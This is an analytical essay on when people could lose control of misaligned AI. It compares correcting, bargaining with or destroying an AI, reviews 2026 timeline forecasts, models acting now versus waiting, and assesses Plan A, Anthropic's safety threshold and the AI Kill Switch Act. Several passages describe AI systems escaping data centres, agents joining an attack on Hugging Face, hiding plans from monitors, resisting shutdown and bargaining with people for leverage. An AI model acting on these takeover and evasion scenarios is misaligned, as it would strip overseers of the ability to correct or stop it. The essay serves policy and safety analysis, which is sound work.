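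Trustworthy AI could also make a shutdown less harmful. In the earlier example, removing a hospital's AI meant 100 more deaths a week. If an older, safer model could take over most of the work and prevent 70 of those deaths, the shutdown would lead to 30 more deaths a week, and officials would need less evidence of danger before they acted.

This argument works best against an AI that has escaped. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI already runs in its developer's data centres, so it has the advantage in computing power. People would also have to know which AI to trust. Suppose three developers each have a 70% chance of building a model that would warn people about a misaligned one. If the chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one model gives a warning. If the models share flaws because the developers trained them in similar ways, the figure could be as low as 70%. Hundreds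 of OpenAI agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason to worry about shared flaws.

The defending AI would also have to be recent. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra said there was a pretty good chance that AI would produce about 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050, compared with 25 years' worth on the ordinary view. That would average 400 years of progress per year, so a trustworthy AI that was one month out of date could be more than 30 years behind in technology.

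### Destroying, bargaining and correcting

How long people keep their leverage depends on whether they want to correct an AI, bargain with it or destroy it.

Correcting an AI means changing its goals or replacing it while the rest of society keeps running. People will probably lose this leverage first, because it depends little on mines or robots. Developers need to find the fault, control the AI's training and have tools that the AI hasn't compromised. They could lose all of that within a year or two of handing most AI research to AI, or sooner if a misaligned model escaped. They could also keep it for decades if supervision improved as fast as the AI did.

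Bargaining requires an AI that needs something from people and believes they might withhold it. If an AI would lose 80% of what it values in a strike, and it sees a 25% chance of one, it should give up as much as 20% to avoid it. Once robots have replaced most workers and the AI would lose only 10%, it should give up no more than 2.5%. A forum post, *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI*, describes kill switches as "democratic leverage" in a similar sense. In its scenario, a human-level AI escapes because it can't be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. The same uncertainty means it can't safely make itself much stronger, which gives it a reason to negotiate.

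People could lose this leverage well before AI is self-sufficient, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people could control them directly. If people lost their leverage several years before Cotra's forecast date for self-sufficiency, that could happen in the early 2030s. Based on Lee's median forecast and his estimate of a decade or more, people might keep their leverage until the 2060s.

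People will probably keep the ability to destroy an AI longer than any other form of leverage, roughly until the AI is self-sufficient and has spread too widely to attack. That could happen in the mid-2030s on Cotra's view and in the 2070s on Lee's. Until then, people could stop the AI by wrecking the power grids and factories it relies on, but people rely on many of these too. Leaders might refuse to wreck them even if they believed the AI was dangerous.

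*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from cases in which it is impossible. A case would be of the first kind if people could no longer correct an AI but could still destroy it. For the second kind, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack.

Suppose people could correct an AI until 2030, bargain with it until 2034 and destroy it until 2037, and the public saw the harm in 2038. The point of no return would come eight years before the visible harm for a government willing only to correct the AI, four years before for one willing to bargain with it, and one year before for one willing to destroy it even if that meant blacking out its own cities.

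## Forecasts of when control will be lost

There are hardly any forecasts of when control of AI will be lost. Forecasters mostly publish dates for AGI or for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One well-known model, included in a review of such forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, starts from the computation that nature needed to produce general intelligence. It gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050.

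A forecast of AI capability can draw on years of data about chips and algorithms, and it doesn't have to account for how governments respond to danger. Forecasting when control will be lost requires specifying a group and its means of keeping control, as does any claim that it will be too late. It also requires estimating what capabilities an AI would need to defeat those means, how long the group would need to decide and act, and how likely the AI is to be misaligned. There are no trend lines for most of these factors. A reader commenting on an August forecast by the AI Futures Project asked for matching forecasts of government policy, calling them "half the battle".

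### How the dates moved in 2026

The project, which Kokotajlo heads, updates its forecasts about once a quarter. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the basis for most of them. Three of its milestones matter here:

- *Automated Coder*: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
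- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the January median dates for top-expert AI. In April, the dates moved earlier when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that AI had improved at programming faster than expected. The dates moved again in November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

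| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder late 2029, top-expert AI December 2030 | Automated Coder early 2032, top-expert AI January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder mid-2028, top-expert AI about mid-2029 | Automated Coder mid-2030, top-expert AI about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AI Researcher December 2028, top-expert AI November 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
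| November 2026 | AI Researcher probably in 2027 | AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

In November the forecasters also gave chances of between 35% and 65% that top-expert AI would arrive before 2028. (The August dates for Kokotajlo come from a reader who asked why AI that matches experts at everything would arrive a month before AI that excels at research. It's a good question, and a reason not to take these medians to the month.)

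The simplest of the project's methods derives such a date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In August, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, guessed that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and thought an uplift of 20 would correspond to an Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If it doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction, the date would be November 2027.

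In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. By August, the project had added coding uplift and company revenue as alternative starting points. All three methods gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging.

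It was less encouraging than it seemed, because the same people had chosen the parameters for all three. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the August set, had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

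The new dates depend heavily on that one report. Simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Among the runs of the forecasters' model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. But METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of 1.3, which would presumably push the dates back. In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. A year later it was December 2030, and now 2027 is again about as likely as not. Anyone who plans around these forecasts should expect them to move by several years.

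### The closest stand-in

Of the three milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher is probably the best proxy for when *developers* lose control. Until then, companies need people to build the next system, and those people may notice that something is wrong. Afterwards, a misaligned AI could design its own successor, as happens in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues give a similar reason for urgency. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position.

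It is still an imperfect substitute, because a company could build a superhuman researcher and keep people in charge of the research, or the system could turn out to be aligned. The project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They can therefore help estimate how much time is left on the present course, but not how likely a loss of control is, which depends on whether people slow AI down.

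The milestone also concerns only AI research. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about what follows. People who expect slow progress usually argue that an AI could excel at AI research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. If they are right, an AI able to outmanoeuvre a government might not exist until years after companies had automated their research.

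The arrival of top-expert AI is therefore a closer match for the date when a government willing to close data centres would lose control, because such an AI would be skilled at hacking, strategy and persuasion. If the government would accept almost any damage to destroy an AI, the relevant date is when AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of that date differ by decades.

### What forecasters say about takeover itself

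Forecasting platforms have asked a few questions about disempowerment and catastrophe, but few people have answered them. By July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting site, had estimated when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive, with a median of September 2027. Only 16 had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* by January 2025, and they put the chance at 7.9%. A very small play-money market on the same question at Manifold stood at 34%. Neither number deserves much weight. Better forecasts would be useful, because the question comes from a study in which AI experts chose it as one of the most informative about catastrophic risk.

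By December 2024, a larger group of 161 people had answered Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), which asks when the catastrophe will happen. Their median forecast was June 2036, with even odds that the date would fall between July 2029 and January 2051. These forecasts assume that there is a catastrophe, so they don't show how likely the group thought one was. They are also forecasts of when the harm happens, not when control is lost. A catastrophe in June 2036 would put the point of no return in June 2035 if the gap between the two is one year, and in June 2026 if it is ten years.

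The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and members of the public. The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

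These forecasts are about deaths, so a permanent takeover that nearly everyone survived would not count, while a plague that terrorists designed with AI's help presumably would. Wording can greatly change such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Will AI fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals* gives a 59% chance of systemic damage by 2046, but its definition of misalignment includes deliberate misuse and the erosion of democracy.

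Experts on the panel seem to expect governments to act on AI before a disaster forces them to. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, experts thought it as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then. They also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But a government might restrict a model because it is good at hacking, without believing that anyone is losing control of it.

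Individual researchers have been more direct. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which would mean between May and November 2027. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. This is the closest a leading researcher has come to a dated forecast of lost control, though it covers when takeover could happen, not when it probably will.

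In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave "something like 50% chance" that the point of no return would come by 2030. The AI Futures Project has since listed that forecast among his median dates for AGI. He may have expected AGI and the point of no return to come at about the same time, but he explained in his writing that year why they might not.

Stuart Russell has said that most people he talks to think the earlier transition has already passed. This is also testimony, not a survey. He meets many AI researchers and executives, so their opinions are worth knowing. But he didn't say how many he had asked or how he had worded the question, and people who worry about control are more likely to discuss it with him.

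### Subtracting the time that action takes

Without a direct forecast, one can estimate the latest date to start a particular action by taking an assumed date on which AI becomes able to defeat it and subtracting the time the action takes. The table below illustrates this, and all of its inputs are assumed. The middle column follows *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the US and China intervene.

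| What people do, and how long it takes | AI can defeat it from January 2028 | From January 2030 | From January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government closes its data centres (3 months) | October 2027 | October 2029 | October 2034 |
| Countries negotiate an agreement and set up inspections quickly (2 years) | January 2026 | January 2028 | January 2033 |
| They do so slowly (5 years) | January 2023 | January 2025 | January 2030 |
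| Researchers finish the necessary safety work (8 years) | January 2020 | January 2022 | January 2027 |

As of December 2026, five of these twelve dates have passed. In the middle column, the last effective date varies by almost eight years depending on the action chosen, slightly more than the seven years between the earliest and latest assumptions about AI.

A quick action can also give a slow one time to finish. Suppose AI is on course to become too powerful in January 2028. A two-year negotiation that began in July 2027 would finish too late. But suppose the relevant governments also order a halt that July, which takes effect in October and lasts two years. The remaining three months of development then begin in October 2029, and the dangerous AI arrives in January 2030. If the halt holds, the negotiators finish with six months to spare. Lifland and colleagues recommend this order, with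 an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

The table treats each capability date as known. If the date is instead equally likely to fall at any time between January 2028 and January 2036, the median forecast is January 2032. If an agreement takes two years to put in place, a government that plans around the median would begin in January 2030 and have a 50% chance of being late. To have a 90% chance of being ready in time, it would need to begin by October 2026.

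### Why nobody can score these forecasts

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes in predicting AI capabilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised the figure to 75%, which means that the progress they had expected in 12 months took 16.

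There may never be a similar comparison for the loss of control. Lifland, describing the race ending on AXRP, said that people in 2030 might still formally approve decisions while having little real power. An observer would see ministers signing documents as before. To establish that the point of no return had passed, the observer would need to know what would have happened if the ministers had refused to sign, but they never refuse. Even after a catastrophe, survivors could disagree about which year had been the last chance.

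Survival doesn't settle the matter either. The longer the expected delay between losing control and visible harm, the less evidence a quiet year provides that control wasn't lost. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people will lose control in 2027, and that the harm would then be equally likely to become visible at any time in the following ten years. If no harm is visible by 2032, half of the futures in which control was lost would still look normal, so the chance that it was lost should fall only from 50% to 33%. If the harm had to appear within one year, a single quiet year would rule out a loss of control in 2027.

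Bets don't help much, because someone who wins by correctly predicting the end of human control may have no use for the money.

Forecasters would learn more from questions about the conditions for keeping control. They could estimate when a company will first let AI train its successor without human approval, or whether a government will manage to close a large data centre within 48 hours in an exercise. People can check the answers, although the wording of the questions still needs care. Two days after the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

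## What each view implies for when to act

A government that can't get a reliable date for the loss of control still has to decide whether to act on AI now or wait for clearer signs of danger. Waiting avoids needless measures if the danger turns out not to exist. But the signs may never come, or may come too late for action to work. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly about forests and pollution.

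### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's classic paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), shows that when people can't undo a choice but expect to learn more, waiting has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that its owners can preserve or clear for farming. Preserving it is worth 320 if its species prove valuable and 60 if they don't. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140.

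Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest today is worth 200. Preserving it for good is worth 190 on average, so an ordinary comparison favours clearing. But owners who wait can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which makes waiting worth 230 on average. The extra 30 over clearing today is the value of what they learn by waiting.

Both sides of the AI debate can argue for delaying steps that are hard to undo. Building a superintelligence may be as hard to undo as clearing a forest, but a powerful regulator or a treaty may also be hard to undo once created.

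The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not it went ahead. Much of what people know about misalignment comes from building and testing AI systems, so a complete halt would keep the choice open but slow the learning. That favours slow development with a lot of testing over a halt, as long as the systems being tested are too weak to do permanent harm.

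### When both mistakes are hard to undo

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case in which both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. A policy costs an unrecoverable $2 billion and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, society will learn whether that figure will permanently become $10 or $30, with even odds.

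Under an ordinary analysis, adopting the policy now is justified because its benefits exceed its costs by $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage is high is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears half as fast, which makes the damage harder to reverse, acting now is better by $162 million.

With the original numbers, acting now also becomes the better choice if cancelling the policy in year ten would recover more than about three quarters of its cost. A government unsure about AI therefore has good reason to start with measures it can reverse.

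Some of the harm from controlling AI would be permanent. Licensing rules could entrench today's biggest companies, and a government could use its power over AI against its opponents. If controls delayed a cure by five years, people would die in that time whom it could have saved. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which supports a slowdown, still describes preventing technological progress as historically one of the worst possible bets. It adds that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, build up while people wait for safer AI.

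Pindyck's result that greater uncertainty favours waiting would be misleading if applied to AI without a change. In the example, widening the two possible damage figures from $10 and $30 to $0 and $40 raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. This happens because the bad outcome makes no difference to the calculation. If the damage proves high, society adopts the policy in year ten, and it still works. After a point of no return, the policy would no longer work, so uncertainty about AI is a reason to wait only to the extent that late action would still succeed.

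### A simple model of acting or waiting

A few quantities are enough to compare the two choices. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, and *q* the chance that a clear sign comes in time if it is. Acting costs *c* and has a chance *e* of preventing the loss, *L*. The expected cost of acting now is

*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

A government that waits pays for action only if a sign comes, but suffers the whole loss if the danger is real and no sign comes. Its expected cost is

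*pq*[*c* + (1 − *e*)*L*] + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

Acting now is therefore better when

*c*(1 − *pq*) < *p*(1 − *q*)*eL*

Suppose the danger has a 10% chance of being real, action works half the time, and the loss would be 100 units. If there is a 90% chance of a warning sign in time to act, acting now rather than waiting is worth a cost of at most 0.55 units. If that chance is only 30%, acting now is worth up to 3.6 units.

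This version assumes that signs never mislead and that late action works as well as early action. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm when there is no danger, and *w* the chance that action works after a sign. The condition becomes

*c*[1 − *pq* − (1 − *p*)*f*] < *p*(*e* − *qw*)*L*

| | Highest cost worth paying now if *q* = 0.9 | If *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms, and late action works as well as early action | 0.55 | 3.6 |
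| A 20% chance of a false alarm if there is no danger | 0.68 | 4.4 |
| Late action works half as often | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Both | 3.8 | 5.0 |

False alarms strengthen the case for acting now, because a government that waits for a sign will sometimes act when it didn't need to. They could also lead officials to ignore real signs, which would lower *q*. In the last cell, the sign is so unreliable and late action so weak that responding to the sign isn't worthwhile. The choice is then between acting now and never acting, and the limit is *peL*, or 5.

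If acting late is less effective, that makes the biggest difference to people who expect reliable warning signs. It raises the loss they should accept to act now from 0.55 to 3.0. Someone can be confident that tests will expose a dangerous AI and still have strong reason to act early, if companies or governments would by then be too dependent on the AI to stop using it.

The views about the point of no return therefore correspond to different numbers. An AI that hides its preparations makes *q* low. Competitive lock-in and damaged public judgement can make *w* low even when everyone sees the signs. If Lee is right that AI will need people for decades, *w* may stay close to *e*, and the case for acting now depends mostly on whether people would notice in time. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that they would.

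The chance of danger matters at least as much as any of this. If *p* is 1% instead of 10%, the 3.6 in the first row falls to 0.35. Similarly, the OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting to learn mattered much less than estimating what the forests were worth. Two people who agree on the length of the gap can still disagree about when to act if one thinks misaligned AI is ten times as likely as the other does.

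### Plan A and a deal before superintelligence

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes an earlier large intervention than the other plans discussed here. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed to the plan, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The chips would go to data centres that both sides could audit. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

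Under the plan, both countries would let AI keep improving up to a limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, and AIs at that level, kept in heavily guarded data centres, would help people solve alignment. This would preserve the learning that a complete halt would lose.

Even this plan relies on some warning signs. In the story, a series of alarming advances convinces the American government that events are getting out of hand, though the advances are evidence of speed rather than harm. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains why he wouldn't wait for more evidence. He worries about hidden failures like Bostrom's treacherous turn, so in the model's terms he thinks *q* is low.

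Even so, work on the monitoring technology needs to start before the president's decision. The interview places that decision in 2028 or 2029, and Astral Codex Ten says the technology would take one to two years to prepare. If the work started only with a decision in mid-2028, it would finish between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, which leaves little or no time to spare.

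The plan also tries to make the deal reversible. Chips would accumulate during a slowdown, and if the agreement collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo therefore wants the countries to agree that if the deal breaks down, they will destroy the data centres built since it began. This may be the hardest part of the plan to believe, since governments would have to destroy their most valuable equipment just when they had stopped trusting each other.

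Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. But he thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn against people under current conditions, so by his estimates the deal is worth making even if it requires great sacrifices. The planners give 5% to 20% odds that something like Plan A will happen. Those odds matter to campaigners but not to a president, who can make the offer. If the deal would work half the time and campaigners give it a 10% chance of being adopted, their own *e* is about 5%.

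Most of the objections are political. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028. The reader also asks why the story never considers a US government takeover of the AI companies, which may be legal and might be popular with voters. Such a takeover could concentrate power in the way the plan is meant to avoid.

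Axios' *First look* lists other obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Kokotajlo told Axios, "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good." That is a fair answer from a planner, but it doesn't settle whether rivals would agree to stop.

### Anthropic's threshold for expected progress

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the details. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a year in which AI capabilities improve as much as they normally would in two, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. The company based its decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

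Letting expectations count is sensible, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time test scores show it. In an October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a filing a week later, it added that this had already happened.

If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, the announcement came at least 118 days late. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't.

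An early trigger helps only if it leads to useful action, and this one doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do more research on security and alignment. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the original filing that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if everyone else did too. Anthropic's decision later in November to delay its next model went slightly further.

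Expectations are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence that METR couldn't publish, and the company hasn't said how much acceleration it expects or when. A company that wanted to avoid reaching a threshold could lower its forecasts. Giving them to an outside evaluator before each new model would make that harder, since the evaluator could compare them with the results.

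### A law that acts after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power over AI systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm. The text of the bill is narrower, because it allows the department to issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred" (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

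The incident need not be a disaster. Any of these would count if it happened outside structured testing:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

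The last item could cover quite minor misbehaviour, so the government might be able to step in long before anyone got hurt. In practice, the bill's exclusions matter more than this list. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, so it apparently wouldn't cover a misaligned AI that a company used only for its own research, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

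The revenue test could leave another gap in the law's coverage. A company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If that test is read literally, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the law might not cover it until 2028. The department would have to update the definitions every year and might be able to close the gap then.

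Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to suspect its own agents, so under this rule a report could have arrived 24 days after the attack began. *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes Moran's separate bill, which would shorten the limit to seven days and also cover dangerous capabilities.

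The most useful part of the Kill Switch Act would apply before any incident. It would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut systems down, under rules due within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The department would also have to consider requiring milder responses to a credible risk, such as slowing a system down or moving essential work to an earlier version.

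An order would be fairly easy to reverse, because the company would have to preserve the model's weights. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk penalties of up to $20 million a day.

In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

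### Waiting for a disaster

In Gardels's article, Stuart Russell quotes an unnamed chief executive who expects governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. This is more a prediction about politics than a recommendation. The bill's progress offers it some support, because four months after an alarming incident without casualties, Congress had proposed a shutdown power but not created one. But legislatures are often slow, and Congress might still pass the bill.

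As a plan, waiting for a disaster requires a good deal of luck. The disaster has to come before the last effective date and leave governments able to function. Officials have to recognize its cause, which took the players in RAND's exercise a week. They then have to choose a response that works. Suppose these are the chances if the danger is real:

- 30% that a large enough disaster comes in time
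- 80% that officials correctly identify the cause
- 50% that they agree on a suitable response quickly enough
- 50% that the response works

The plan succeeds 6% of the time. The first number is a guess, but the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies a similar chance of a large AI-driven disaster by 2035. Many such disasters would involve people misusing AI. A misaligned AI that was hiding its plans would try hard not to cause one.

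The executive might reply that early action is even less likely to succeed because nobody will support it. That would be a good reason to wait if people had only one attempt, but they usually have more. If early efforts have a 10% chance of success and their failure doesn't affect the chances later, trying both gives about 15%. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point by citing Milton Friedman's remark that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready.

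### Preparing the ability to stop

If preparation raises the chance that late action works from 25% to 50%, then in the model, with *p* at 10% and *L* at 100, it is worth 25 × *pq*, where *q* is the chance of a sign in time. That is 2.25 if *q* is 90% and 0.75 if *q* is 30%. People who expect clear signs should therefore value the ability to stop more than people who don't, because they are more likely to use it in time. People who want to act now need much the same tools.

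Some of those tools are cheap. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the first hardware for verifying an agreement would cost less than $10 billion, and building it into new data centres would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to their cost. Kokotajlo also recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and building up the government's own expertise in AI, and none of these measures commits anyone to a slowdown.

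Some items on his list are harder to agree on. For example, he suggests that companies might have to spend 80% of their computing power on serving customers and 20% on research. That would slow progress whether or not the danger was real, so it is a form of acting now.

Companies and governments could also practise shutdowns. A hospital could move its work to an older model for a day to learn how much harm a shutdown would do, and fixing the problems it found would make a real one less harmful. The ability to order a shutdown has its own risks, since a hacker could trigger one and a government could threaten one for political reasons. Requiring several people to approve an order and courts to review it quickly would reduce both risks, though every extra approval takes time.

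People who prefer to wait could also say in advance which signs would change their minds, and what they would then support. For example, they might agree that if an AI resists shutdown outside a test, its developer should stop using it for research until outsiders have investigated. A careful AI could avoid showing any of these signs, but if one did appear, officials wouldn't have to start by arguing about whether it counted.
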